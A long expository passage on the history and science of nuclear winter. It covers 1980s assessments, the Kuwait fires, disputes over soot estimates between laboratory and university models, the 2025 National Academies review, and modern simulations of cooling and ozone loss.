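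SCOPE expected only a thin veil of smoke over the Southern Hemisphere. Cooling in the southern mid-latitudes would probably not exceed several degrees, and average doses from global fallout would be about a twentieth of those in the north. The 1983 biology paper's case for a threat to the whole species had depended on the cold and darkness crossing the equator. SCOPE allowed for more severe southern cooling but thought it less probable.

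The second volume examined how little cooling it would take to ruin a harvest, and Harwell and Harwell (1986) summarised its findings in *Nuclear Famine*. Each degree of average cooling shortens the growing season in the main northern grain regions by about ten days, and crops also ripen more slowly in the cold. In a model of Canadian wheat, a drop of one degree made little difference, two degrees eliminated most of the growing area, and three ended production. Rice was even more sensitive, as one or two nights below 15 °C at the wrong time would leave the plants alive but without grain. Even with no change in climate, the loss of fertiliser, fuel and pesticides could cut harvests by up to half.

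Agriculture would therefore fail with far less cooling than climate modellers were arguing about. Harwell and Harwell thought a few degrees would be enough, which made much of that argument irrelevant to food. They estimated that the direct effects of a large war could kill several hundred million people and that indirect effects, mostly starvation, could kill one to four billion.

Many of those deaths would be in countries that no bomb had hit. Harwell and Harwell (1985), in *Integration of Effects on Human Populations*, used Japan as an example. If its people lived on minimal rations and ate all the grain then fed to animals, home production plus imports could feed about 150% of the population. Without imports, the figure fell to about 50%, even if Japan suffered no attack and no cooling. These calculations assumed that each country would give food only to people who would eventually survive.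 The Harwells called this clearly unrealistic, so a real famine would be worse. They expected few people to die directly of cold as long as clothing and fuel lasted.

The world's population was nearly five billion, so even the highest estimate of deaths left hundreds of millions alive. Sagan drew a lower number of survivors from the report. If every nation had to live on local farming without outside supplies, the planet could support about a tenth of its population. If farming ended and people lived by hunting and gathering, it could support about 50 million. Sagan pointed out that this excluded deaths from blast, fallout, disease and cold. The famine SCOPE described would perhaps be the worst in history. Still, 50 million is ten thousand times the 5,000 survivors that forecasting studies often use as the limit for extinction, which gave a reason to doubt that everyone would die.

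### "Nuclear Winter Reappraised"

Schneider told Congress in March 1985 that the uncertainty was like playing Russian roulette without knowing how many of the revolver's six chambers were loaded, only that the number was probably more than zero. Sagan repeated the comparison and asked whether anyone would behave very differently with one loaded chamber than with five.

In the summer of 1986, Thompson and Schneider reassessed nuclear winter in *Foreign Affairs*, the journal that had carried Sagan's policy argument. In *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), they withdrew the two conclusions that had most distinguished nuclear winter from earlier warnings. They no longer saw a realistic prospect of human extinction, and they found no sharp threshold at which a war would begin to wreck the climate. They judged the apocalyptic outcomes described in 1983 extremely improbable, but did not give a numerical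 probability.

They still expected famine, and thought that climatic disruption, fallout, ozone loss and the breakdown of basic services might together endanger more people than the explosions would. "Nuclear autumn" became a common name for this milder forecast, although autumn temperatures in July would be disastrous for rice farmers.

Opponents treated the change as a defeat for the theory. In *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, published in *The Wall Street Journal* in November 1986, Seitz (1986) wrote that the theory had been laid to rest alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb". This went well beyond the conclusions of Thompson and Schneider, who had abandoned the claim that nuclear war would cause extinction but not the claim that it could cause mass starvation.

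Sagan and Turco did not accept that the predictions had collapsed. At the 1985 symposium where Sagan argued with Anspaugh, Turco had already said that the theory was better supported than ever. Sagan added that military planners always prepared for the worst the Soviet Union could do but wanted to assume the best about the climate until somebody proved otherwise.

These arguments support taking nuclear winter seriously, but similar temperatures in Kansas and Ukraine would not restore the claim that nobody in New Zealand would survive.

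In 1989, Thomas Malone wrote to *The Scientist* that SCOPE had resolved the nuclear winter question in 1985, and Robert Ehrlich wrote back to disagree. The next year, the five TTAPS scientists published their own revision in *Science*. Browne (1990) reported in the *New York Times* article *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* that they now expected a smaller drop in temperature. They still supported the general idea. They expected rain to remove 10 to 25% of the smoke at first, less than SCOPE had assumed, and land temperatures to stay several degrees below normal for one to three years.

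The estimates for a large war between the superpowers compare as follows.

| Calculation | Cooling of land in the northern mid-latitudes |
|---|---|
| TTAPS, 1983 | About 35 °C, or about 25 °C inland after allowing for the oceans; no seasons |
| First three-dimensional models, 1983–84 | About 20 °C, varying widely by region |
| SCOPE, 1985 | 20–40 °C under dense smoke within days of a summer war, then weeks of autumn or early-winter temperatures; much less in winter |
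| Models of the early 1990s | 10–20 °C on average |

The last row comes from Johns Hopkins APL. According to its review, these later models also predicted that monsoons would collapse and that the ocean would still be up to 5 °C colder after twenty months. The rows are not strictly comparable, because some give a peak and others an average, and the amounts of smoke differ.

### Two views on recovery

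The US Institute of Medicine held the symposium and published the papers in 1986. It asked Sagan and Anspaugh to write separate closing chapters on the long-term consequences of nuclear war and the prospects for recovery.

Sagan said little about how a society might rebuild. He returned to his fear that separate harms would make each other worse, now using birds and insects as an example. Cold, darkness and radiation would kill many birds, but insects would survive better and multiply because there would be fewer birds to eat them. The insects would spread disease to people who had no hospitals and whose immune systems were weakened by radiation. He thought epidemics were likely. He defended the cautious 1983 wording on extinction, which had never said that the end of the species was guaranteed. He also pointed out that most species that have ever lived are extinct, and that something like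 nuclear winter had probably killed the dinosaurs.

Anspaugh thought that nobody could know the long-term effects, because nobody firmly understood how the war would change the climate or how to predict the effects of that change on living things. But he doubted that any major ecosystem would be completely destroyed, though he ranked tropical rainforest as both highly sensitive and slow to recover. He speculated that damaged ecosystems would stabilize, perhaps in a different form. Whole harvests might fail, he thought, but farmers could re-establish their crops over the long term "if the required energy and infrastructure are available".

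That condition is the difficult part, because SCOPE expected a war to cut off fuel, fertiliser and trade, which Anspaugh's farmers would largely depend on. Neither Sagan nor Anspaugh explained how survivors would get them back, or how long it would take. Sagan mostly argued that people should act on a serious possibility, while Anspaugh's main concern was that scientists should not present a possibility as a finding. Anspaugh was struck by how readily others at the symposium took predictions at face value, and suspected they did so because they hoped the results would help prevent a war.

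### The Kuwait oil fires

Nobody can test nuclear winter directly, but oil fires in Kuwait in 1991 tested part of the theory. In early nuclear winter papers, much of the soot came from burning oil, which makes very black smoke. Iraq had invaded Kuwait and threatened to set fire to the country's oil wells. In January 1991, Sagan and the physicist Fred Singer gave opposing forecasts on ABC's *Nightline*. Sagan thought serious effects were likely enough that they should influence the war plans.

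Retreating Iraqi forces set fire to about 600 wells, and crews put out the last of the fires in November. Earlier warnings were based on 300 to 500 burning wells, so the forecast did not fail because there were too few fires.

| | Sagan's forecast | Singer's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the smoke | About 15 km, in the stratosphere | About 0.9 km | Mostly about 3 km, with a few plumes up to 6 km |
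| Time in the air | Long enough to affect harvests far away | Three to five days | A few days at most |
| Effects | Like those of Tambora in 1815, reaching South Asia and perhaps the whole Northern Hemisphere | Short-lived | Darkness at noon and 4–6 °C of cooling around the Gulf |

Sagan's predicted smoke height was about five times too high for a typical plume, and Singer's was less than a third of the real height. But the outcome depended on whether the smoke would rise above the rain, and Singer correctly predicted that it would not. Sagan acknowledged his mistake in *The Demon-Haunted World*, writing that "not much smoke reached stratospheric altitudes and Asia was spared".

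Critics of nuclear winter think the 1991 Kuwait oil fires tested the theory's main assumptions. In 1990, the TTAPS scientists had argued that fires at 100 oil refineries could bring on a small nuclear winter. The atmospheric scientist Peter Hobbs, who studied the Kuwait smoke for the National Science Foundation, found less soot than nuclear winter modellers had assumed and no appreciable self-lofting, in which smoke rises because sunlight heats it. He said some of the modellers' numbers were probably "a little overblown".

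Defenders answer that an oil well is a poor model of a city. Each well sent up its own narrow plume, which mixed with the surrounding air and thinned out before rising far. A burning city would heat many square kilometres at once, and the middle of the broad column of smoke would mix with much less outside air. Later simulations supported this difference, although one of the main ones left out the removal of smoke by rain.

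The 1991 Kuwait oil fires are good evidence against Sagan's forecast that their smoke would reach the stratosphere, and against high estimates of soot from burning oil. They are weaker evidence about burning cities, because no cities burned. But Sagan did not stress that difference beforehand. Defenders who relied on it afterwards were explaining a failed prediction, which should have made them less confident even if the explanation is correct.

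### Charges of political bias

In 1985 *Reason* magazine accused promoters of the nuclear winter hypothesis of using it to advance causes such as unilateral disarmament and the nuclear freeze, a proposed halt to new weapons. Singer later called the hypothesis "politics disguised as science" in a piece published by the Independent Institute, and said its authors had contrived their assumptions to get the result they wanted.

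Sagan argued openly for deep cuts in arsenals, which is strong evidence of a political purpose, but the evidence that he and his colleagues rigged the calculation is much weaker. Johns Hopkins APL counts eleven full studies in the years after TTAPS, by more than 25 researchers in four countries. The Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency and the Department of Energy provided some of the funding. Many of the studies found smaller effects than TTAPS, but most still found significant ones.

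The complaints about publicity are harder to dismiss, because some came from people who shared Sagan's aims. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a blog post hostile to the theory, quotes the president of the arms-control group Council for a Livable World calling the campaign the worst misrepresentation of science to the public he could remember. The post draws on material from Seitz, and when Martin checked some of Seitz's earlier quotations, he found that not all of them were reliable.

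Sagan, for his part, objected to who controlled the research. The US government had promised $50 million over five years but provided $5.5 million in the first, much of it for work already under way. Only $500,000 went to the National Science Foundation. Most of the rest went to the Defense Department and the weapons laboratories, which he suspected of being captives of the prevailing wisdom. Simple bias does not explain the laboratories' results, since Livermore scientists produced some of the most sceptical work on smoke, while Los Alamos scientists showed how self-lofting could prolong the cold.

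His complaint about biology was better supported. He said virtually none of the money was for biological research, because officials wanted to be sure of the physical effects first. Anspaugh described one modest exception, a Livermore contract with the University of Wisconsin to grow wheat, potatoes, soybeans and pine in simulated nuclear winter conditions. How the cold would lead to deaths remained among the least studied questions, though any claim about extinction depends on it.

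Both governments also used the theory when it suited them. Soviet officials treated nuclear winter as proven, and the CIA concluded that they were exploiting it for foreign propaganda. The political scientist Leon Gouré told Congress in 1984 that there was no public sign that the theory had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. President Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his planned missile defences.

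After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, governments and scientists lost interest in nuclear winter. Research had almost stopped by 1994 and did not revive until 2007, when some of the same scientists reported severe results from newer models.

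## How much smoke a modern nuclear war would put into the stratosphere

The scientists who revived the subject in 2007 began with a much smaller war than the TTAPS baseline of 5,000 megatons. In their scenario, India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities, with a combined yield of 1.5 megatons. Toon, Turco and colleagues calculated in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007) that the fires would still produce several teragrams of soot. Most of the later disagreement is about the inputs to their calculation.

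### From bombs to soot

The estimate is a product, much like the one for smoke in 1983:

soot in the stratosphere = bombs on cities × area burned per bomb × fuel load × share of the fuel that burns × share of burned fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that reaches the stratosphere

Fuel load is the mass of burnable material per unit of ground area.

The team assumed that every bomb would be aimed at the most densely populated places it could find, rather than military targets, and would burn 13 square kilometres, the area that burned at Hiroshima. It found no detailed survey of the fuel in Indian or Pakistani cities, so it estimated the fuel from the population. Rich countries around 1980 had about 11 tonnes of wood, oil products, plastics and asphalt roofing per person. At that rate, a square kilometre with 30,000 residents holds 330,000 tonnes of fuel, or 33 grams per square centimetre.

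The team then assumed that all of this fuel would burn and that about 2% of its mass would become soot. Wood makes up 83% of the fuel but produces only about 40% of the soot, because the other materials give off six to ten times as much soot per tonne. Rain from clouds created by the fire removes a fifth of the soot early on, leaving soot equal to 1.6% of the fuel's mass.

| Step | Indian cities | Pakistani cities |
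|---|---|---|
| Bombs | 50 | 50 |
| Area burned | 650 km² | 650 km² |
| Average fuel load | 35 g/cm² | 28 g/cm² |
| Fuel burned | 228 Tg | 182 Tg |
| Soot left after early rain | 3.6 Tg | 2.9 Tg |

The total is about 6.5 Tg. Toon and his colleagues described their assumptions that all the fuel burns and that rain removes little of the soot as upper limits. They also suspected that people in poorer cities own less that can burn. Large cities in developing countries had about 0.4 times as many vehicles per person as those in rich countries and produced about half as much solid waste. The researchers suggested multiplying the fuel estimate by a third to a half, but did not apply this correction to their published totals. Applying it lowers the total to between 2.2 and 3.3 Tg.

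Other evidence suggested the fuel figure might be too low. The population method gives an average of 12 g/cm² for the 50 most crowded target areas in the United States, but an older study of model American cities estimated loads of up to 63 g/cm² in the densest centres.

How high the smoke rises depends much more on the fire than on the bomb's explosion. The fires at Hiroshima released over a thousand times as much energy as the explosion, spread over several hours. Even so, the team expected fires of this size to put little smoke directly into the stratosphere. Most would stop just below it, in the upper troposphere, and then rise further by self-lofting, as sunlight heated the smoke and the air around it.

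Robock, Oman and colleagues (2007), in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*, put 5 Tg of soot into the upper troposphere of a climate model. In the simulation, sunlight lifted the soot high into the stratosphere, where it stayed for years. They did not simulate the fires, so their claim that soot would first reach the upper troposphere, at roughly the height of a cruising airliner, depended on older plume studies and evidence from forest fires.

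### The Los Alamos simulation

Jon Reisner and colleagues at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory tried to fill that gap in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018). For the same war, they simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then passed the result to a climate model. They modeled the fuel on a generic American suburb.

The simulated fires produced about 3.7 Tg of soot, close to the earlier estimates. But only 0.20 to 0.24 Tg, or about 6%, rose above 12 kilometres, which the researchers took as the upper limit of weather. Rain and other processes soon removed most of the rest, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

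They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg of soot between about 9 and 13 kilometres, as Robock's team had done, and got similar changes in temperature and rainfall. The two groups therefore roughly agree on what soot does at that height but disagree about how much gets there. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their opposite conclusions to differences in how they treat the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an explosion.

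Alan Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen published a comment on the Los Alamos paper in 2019. They argued that Reisner's team had simulated the wrong kind of fire, and the team answered four of their objections in *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019).

Their first objection was that a suburb contains too little fuel. The Los Alamos team responded with new simulations. One had about 4 g/cm² of fuel, a traditional minimum for a firestorm, and another had about 73 g/cm², twice Toon's average for the Indian targets. The fire with the most fuel became a firestorm. Scaled up to the whole war, it produced about 24 Tg of soot, of which 1.5 Tg reached the stratosphere. That share was still only about 6%, which is evidence against the idea that a firestorm automatically carries most of its soot into the stratosphere. But 1.5 Tg is over six times the original result and nearly a third of the amount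 Robock's team had used.

Robock and his co-authors also thought the simulated wind was too strong, since wind can spread a fire sideways and stop it from becoming a firestorm. The Los Alamos team replied that the surface wind in its simulation was 2.4 metres per second, a light breeze too slow to prevent a firestorm. This seems to answer the objection.

The third objection, about moisture, is harder to answer. As damp air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses into cloud and releases latent heat, which pushes the air higher. The Los Alamos team simulated its fires in dry air and agreed that moisture needed more work. Tarshish and Romps (2022) found that firestorm plumes need latent heat to reach the stratosphere. If they are right, a dry simulation would show little soot reaching the stratosphere even if a real fire put a lot there. But moisture also produces rain, which removes soot.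 Toon's team expected rain to remove little, because smoke fills a cloud with so many particles that its droplets stay too small to fall. The National Academies committee that reviewed the field in 2025 still listed removal by rain as a major unknown.

Finally, the simulation covered only 40 minutes. The bomb at Hiroshima exploded at 8:15 in the morning, fires took about half an hour to become widespread, and the violent firestorm lasted from about 11:00 to 15:00. A 40-minute simulation of Hiroshima would have ended before the firestorm began. Reisner's team had a reasonable defence for its suburb, where the fires were already dying down after 40 minutes. That defence is weaker for the simulation with the most fuel, which had roughly 70 times as much as the suburb but produced only about six times as much soot. Much of the fuel was probably still unburned when the simulation stopped.

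### The Livermore test

In 2020, Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory published *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, which did more to explain the disagreement than the exchange of comments had. They varied the fuel, simulated individual plumes with a weather model, and put the resulting soot into a climate model.

When the simulated fires burned 1 g/cm² of fuel, about what a suburb holds, the soot stayed low, soon washed out and had no effect on the global climate. When they burned 16 g/cm² and behaved like large city fires of the past, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years. Earlier studies of the same war had found effects lasting 8 to 15 years.

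One team had therefore come close to both earlier results, mainly by changing the amount of fuel. More fuel produces more soot and a hotter fire, which sends the soot higher. With Toon's soot factor, 100 fires that burn 1 g/cm² produce only 0.2 Tg of soot, which would have little effect even if all of it reached the stratosphere. At 16 g/cm², they produce 3.3 Tg.

The Livermore team assumed that all 16 g/cm² of fuel would burn, but did not show that a modern city would burn this way. It called for better measurements of fuel in cities. Even the Los Alamos simulation with the most fuel sent up only 6% of its soot, which is hard to reconcile with the Livermore result. The difference may come from the dry air or the short run, but nobody can be sure until both models simulate the same fire.

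The historian Andrew Ross (2025) sees a political pattern in the dispute. In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, he writes that university scientists and civilian agencies have generally found severe effects, while scientists at Los Alamos and Livermore have played them down. Sagan's argument that a large first strike would be suicidal, if it holds, weakens the case for the weapons the laboratories design. Ross also complains that the laboratories do not work with the university teams. His concern about incentives is reasonable, but the Livermore paper fits the pattern poorly, since it found global cooling from dense city fires. Some of the university scientists, for their part, have argued publicly against nuclear weapons.

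### Evidence from real fires

Researchers need to know whether a firestorm would form before they can estimate how high its smoke would rise. *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the most important distinction and finds no fair way to turn the evidence into a probability. Hiroshima was a flat, dense city built mostly of wood, and it was bombed in dry summer weather with little wind. At Nagasaki, hills shielded part of the city and the fire was less violent.

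Modern cities contain much less structural wood. In Tehran, for example, about two-thirds of buildings are masonry, just over a quarter are steel and 4% are reinforced concrete. The contents of these buildings still burn. One survey of Indian offices found 1.9 g/cm² of fuel on each floor, close to the British figure, so ten storeys would hold about 19 grams above each square centimetre of the building's footprint. Streets and open ground lower the average for a district. It is less clear whether such buildings would burn together, or whether the blast would bury much of the fuel under concrete.

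Past firestorms left little evidence of how much smoke reaches the stratosphere. Observers estimated that the cloud over Hamburg in 1943 rose to about 9 kilometres. Toon's team calculated that the five great city fires of the Second World War (Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki) might have sent up 5% as much soot as the team's hypothetical war. The instruments of the time could not have detected so little soot, so the lack of any record doesn't support either side.

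Wildfires have provided better evidence because satellites can track their smoke. In August 2017, fires in western Canada sent smoke to about 12 kilometres. In *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere to form a persistent plume*, Yu and colleagues (2019) reported that solar heating raised the smoke to 23 kilometres within two months, and that satellites could detect it for more than eight months. Torres and colleagues (2020) also tracked this smoke into the stratosphere by satellite. After the Australian fires of 2019–20, one patch of smoke rose to about 35 kilometres.

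These records make self-lofting much harder to doubt than it was after the Kuwait fires. The Canadian smoke rose 11 kilometres even though only about 2% of it was soot. Smoke from a burning city would probably be blacker and absorb more sunlight.

The Canadian fires do not show that most of a city's soot would rise high enough for this to begin. They probably put only a few thousand tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, compared with five million tonnes in Robock's simulation. Reisner's team cited large forest fires as evidence for its own view because none has noticeably cooled the world, but fires that put so little soot into the stratosphere would not be expected to.

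The shape of a fire also affects how high its smoke rises. A forest fire usually advances as a long, thin front. One in Alberta in 2001, which put smoke into the lower stratosphere helped by unusual weather, was about 25 kilometres long and half a kilometre wide. A city fire would be much broader, and defenders of the nuclear winter theory stressed this difference after the Kuwait oil fires. In the models that Toon's team reviewed, fires wider than about 10 kilometres sent smoke well into the stratosphere, but the fire from one Hiroshima-sized bomb would be about 4 kilometres across.

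### A larger war

India and Pakistan have enough weapons to fight the smaller war, but the question of extinction concerns larger ones. Many climate studies assume that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia would produce 150 Tg of soot, about 30 times the amount in Robock's simulation of the smaller war. The actual amount would depend heavily on where the bombs fell.

Big bombs make less soot per kiloton than small ones. Toon's team found that small bombs on city centres would produce about 100 times as much smoke per kiloton as the high-yield weapons in older studies. A big bomb also burns the suburbs, which have less fuel per square kilometre than the centre, and the areas burned by several big bombs often overlap.

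The same method gives a rough figure for a modern war. Toon, Robock and Turco estimate in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Physics Today, 2008) that each square kilometre of a rich country's cities holds 11 tonnes of fuel per person plus 8,000 tonnes. Take an invented scenario in which 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons hit separate urban areas with an average of 3,000 people per square kilometre. The fuel load is then about 41,000 tonnes per square kilometre, or 4.1 g/cm². If the burned area grows in proportion to the yield, each warhead burns about 87 square kilometres. Multiplying the total fuel in the burned areas by Toon's 1.6% gives about 57 Tg of soot.

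If only 100 of the warheads hit cities, and the rest hit missile silos and remote bases, the fires produce less than 6 Tg of soot. The fuel load in this example is also close to the traditional minimum for a firestorm, and falls between the two fuel loads that gave opposite results at Livermore. So even if the fires produced 57 Tg of soot at the ground, much less could reach the stratosphere.

### The National Academies report of 2025

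The US Congress asked for a review partly because the published studies contradicted each other. The National Academies committee released its report in June 2025. It proposed four scenarios for future studies to use as starting points: a 2,000-warhead war between major powers, a moderate strategic exchange of 400 warheads, a regional war of 150 warheads and a single explosion. All four take place in the Northern Hemisphere.

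The National Academies committee expected military planners to choose mostly targets outside cities. If it is right, many published soot estimates are too high, because they are based on attacks on the most crowded places. The committee was cautious about this, however, and recommended that military experts draw up a fuller set of scenarios with a realistic mix of targets.

The committee considered climate modelling relatively reliable. It found more uncertainty at both ends of the chain, in the fires and their emissions, and in how ecosystems, economies and people would respond. It also considered the course of the war itself hard to predict. Its more specific findings about fire match the points in dispute between the laboratories:

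- Researchers know much less about the fuel in cities than about the fuel in forests, and it varies greatly around the world.
- The amounts of soot and other carbon that the fires would give off are highly uncertain, as are the properties of the particles.
- Atmospheric models can predict the height of a plume fairly well if they have the right heat from the fire, but fire models often cannot supply it.

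Researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, or how much firefighters could do. The committee concluded that reasonable assumptions could give "vastly different outcomes for the same scenario". It did not say whether Los Alamos or Rutgers was closer to the truth. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, committee members said at the study's launch that only the larger scenarios would be likely to put particles into the stratosphere with global effects, and that for smaller wars this would depend on the context.

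Radioactive fallout was outside the committee's task. The committee did no modelling of its own, so its report contains no better estimate to replace the 5 Tg or 150 Tg used in the climate studies.

The committee mainly asked for model comparisons, in which several teams run different models on the same inputs. Climate scientists have run more than 30 such projects on other questions. Under the committee's plan, specialists in fuel, fire and plumes would each work out the highest and lowest plausible results for their step, and the next group would use those as fixed inputs. If two models still disagreed, the difference would have to come from the models, because both had started from the same fire. The committee addressed the request to US government agencies, and it is unclear whether work has begun.

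The report also recommended that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs the weapons laboratories, coordinate the research on urban fuel. Schiff objects that outsiders could not check work that relied on secret war plans, and that the report largely leaves out scientists abroad. A survey of what is in ordinary buildings would not need to be secret, so at least part of the work could be open.

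The United Nations has started a separate review through its Independent Scientific Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War, which the General Assembly voted to create in December 2024. China voted in favour, the United States abstained, and Russia, France and the United Kingdom voted against. The panel has 21 members and is due to report by the end of 2027. It was still at work in November 2026, according to Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026).

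### Which measurements would help most

The amount of soot could depend more on how many warheads hit cities than on any physical input, since a war with no burning cities would produce little soot. That number depends on war plans and on what leaders decide during the war, so no measurement can settle it. The physical inputs are easier to study. The ranges below are for the war between India and Pakistan.

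| Input | Range | Highest divided by lowest | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel load | 1 to 35 g/cm² | 35 | Surveys of buildings and their contents in likely target cities |
| Share of soot that reaches the stratosphere | About 6% to 80% | 13 | Simulations of one agreed fire, in moist air and lasting for hours, checked against measurements of large real fires |
| Share of burned fuel that becomes soot | 0.8% to 3.5% | 4 | Test burns of modern building contents and rubble |

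Toon's team expected 80% of the smoke to survive the early rain. Using that figure means assuming that sunlight then lifts all of the remaining smoke. The last row combines the team's highest and lowest values for each material. Toon's team assumed that 100% of the fuel burns, and the table omits this share because there is no good lower figure for it.

The first two inputs are linked, since a fire with more fuel is hotter and sends its smoke higher. A fuel survey would therefore help estimate both, and it is probably the cheapest of these measurements. Toon and his colleagues called for one in developing countries in 2007 and thought it would be relatively easy. If loads turned out to be near 1 g/cm² across most targets, heavy soot in the stratosphere would be unlikely even after a large war on cities. Loads of 16 g/cm² or more would make the severe estimates much more plausible, though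 researchers would still need to learn how much of that fuel burns.

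## From smoke to cooling, crop loss and deaths from hunger

Climate scientists can calculate what a given amount of soot would do, whatever future fuel surveys show. Since 2007 they have mostly used 5 Tg for a war between India and Pakistan and 150 Tg for one between the United States and Russia. Both amounts are disputed, and scientists use them as assumptions rather than forecasts.

### Why soot stays up for years in modern models

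In most models of the 1980s, smoke cleared within weeks or months, partly because the models were too shallow and the runs too short. Smoke could not rise past the top of a model, which was 20 kilometres above the ground in the one Covey and his colleagues used and 32 kilometres in the one the Los Alamos team used to simulate self-lofting. Covey and his colleagues ran their simulations for 20 days, and the Los Alamos team could simulate only 40 days, so neither could show a second winter.

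In *Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals*, Robock, Oman and Stenchikov (2007) used a NASA climate model that extended to an altitude of 80 kilometres and included a full ocean. In ten-year runs, they simulated the release of 150 Tg of soot over the United States and Russia at about airliner cruising altitude. Sunlight heated the soot, causing it to rise into the upper stratosphere.

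Scientists describe how long such particles last by their e-folding time, the time their mass takes to fall to about 37% of its starting value. This was 4.6 years for the 150 Tg of soot, compared with about one year for particles from a large volcanic eruption and about a week for smoke in the lower atmosphere. Volcanic particles mostly reflect sunlight, so they don't heat up and rise as soot does. They are also larger, so they fall faster.

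Soot also weakens the circulation that would normally remove it. Air rises slowly into the stratosphere over the tropics, drifts towards the poles and sinks there, taking particles with it. Soot slows this movement by warming the stratosphere and cooling the ground. Mills, Toon and colleagues simulated the smaller war in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014) and found that 5 Tg of soot more than halved the speed of the rising tropical air.

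Robock's team had given every soot particle one fixed size, but real particles collide and stick together. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, repeated the 150 Tg war in a newer model that extended to an altitude of 140 kilometres and let the particles grow. They reached more than ten times the size assumed in 2007, and after about two years they began to fall out quickly. The e-folding time dropped to 3.5 years. After ten years less than 2 Tg was left, compared with 19 Tg in the older model.

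This correction shortened the simulated nuclear winter but did not make its first years milder, partly because larger particles block more light while they are in the air. The simulated cold probably still lasts too long, because neither model included the organic compounds that make up much of real smoke or the slow chemical breakdown of soot that sunlight may cause. In a 2016 study of the smaller war, Pausata and colleagues found that the organic compounds make the particles grow and fall sooner.

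### How cold it gets

The table gives the main results. All temperatures are global averages, compared with a world without the war.

| Study | Soot | Largest cooling | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 (India and Pakistan) | 5 Tg | 1.25 °C | Close to the peak for three to four years, then more than 0.5 °C until year ten |
| Mills and colleagues, 2014 | 5 Tg | 1.6 °C, in year five | About 1.1 °C after ten years, and 0.25–0.5 °C after twenty |
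| Robock and colleagues, 2007 (United States and Russia) | 50 Tg | Slightly less than half the 150 Tg result | Similar timing to the 150 Tg run |
| Robock and colleagues, 2007 (United States and Russia) | 150 Tg | Nearly 9 °C | 7–8 °C for several years, and about 4 °C after ten |
| Coupe and colleagues, 2019 | 150 Tg | Just over 9 °C | About 6 °C in year six, and 0.5–1 °C for up to 15 years |

At the depth of the last ice age, the world was about 5 °C colder than it is now. The 150 Tg war would cool the world by more than that within a year.

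Land cools more than the global average, which includes the oceans. In the simulation by Coupe and colleagues, the interiors of North America and Eurasia were at least 20 °C colder than normal for up to three summers. In Iowa, the daily minimum temperature rose above freezing only once in the first two years. The growing season, which the team defined as the longest run of days without frost, fell below 25 days everywhere in Russia and below 50 days across much of the interior of the United States. The summer monsoon in southern Asia did not return for at least seven years, and world rainfall fell by up to 58%.

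Inland, this cooling is nearly as severe as TTAPS predicted in 1983, and it lasts for years instead of months. It is still far milder than the cooling after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, which biologists used as a comparison in 1983. In the 150 Tg simulations, the ground gets 30–40% of normal sunlight for the first six months. The fires after the asteroid impact put tens of thousands of teragrams of soot into the air, and sunlight fell well below 1% of normal, the level at which photosynthesis in the ocean largely stops.

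Each additional ton of soot causes less cooling than the last, because less sunlight is left to block. A third as much soot therefore gives almost half as much cooling. Even if the 150 Tg figure is too high and the true amount is 50 Tg, the world would still cool by about as much as in an ice age, at least for a few years.

For the 5 Tg war, models differ more on how long the cold lasts than on how deep it gets. Mills's team compared its results with those of Robock's team and a third group, led by Andrea Stenke, and all three had found similar peak cooling. Sunlight returned to normal after ten years in Stenke's model, but after twenty in Mills's. The surface then stayed cool for several more years because the upper ocean had lost so much heat and sea ice had spread.

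Location also matters. In *Nuclear Conflict in Eastern Europe*, Ranjithkumar, Mayne and colleagues (2026) simulated a war on the border between Ukraine and Russia that put 5 Tg into the stratosphere. According to the preprint, the Northern Hemisphere cooled by about 1 °C in the first year, and Russia by up to 5 °C. The University of Exeter, where the team works, says the climate effects lasted about six years and around 40% of the long-lived radioactive material came down in the Southern Hemisphere.

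These groups are not fully independent. Robock is an author of every study in the table, and Toon of most of them. The two 150 Tg simulations also released the soot in the same places and at the same height, so their agreement is not evidence that fires would put it there. Still, Stenke's group used its own model and found similar cooling, and the Los Alamos scientists also found similar cooling when they started from the same 5 Tg. If the soot is there, the cooling is probably the best-supported step in the chain.

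### The return of the ozone argument

Soot damages ozone by heating the stratosphere, whereas the ozone argument of the 1970s concerned nitrogen oxides from the fireballs. In the simulation by Mills and colleagues, 5 Tg of soot warmed the stratosphere by more than 30 °C for five years. The reactions that destroy ozone run faster in warmer air. The warming also let more water vapour into the stratosphere, where it feeds more ozone-destroying reactions.

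As a result, global ozone was 20–25% lower from the second year to the fifth, and the loss in the middle latitudes reached 30–40%. In North America, a fair-skinned person who now burns after ten minutes in the midday June sun would burn after about six.

In *Extreme ozone loss following nuclear war resulting in enhanced surface ultraviolet radiation*, Charles Bardeen and colleagues (2021) found that a larger war, producing 150 Tg of soot, would destroy up to 75% of the world's ozone, and that the loss would last about 15 years. At first the soot would block much of the extra ultraviolet light. Exposure would peak later, when the soot had thinned but the ozone had not recovered, and farmers might be replanting by then.

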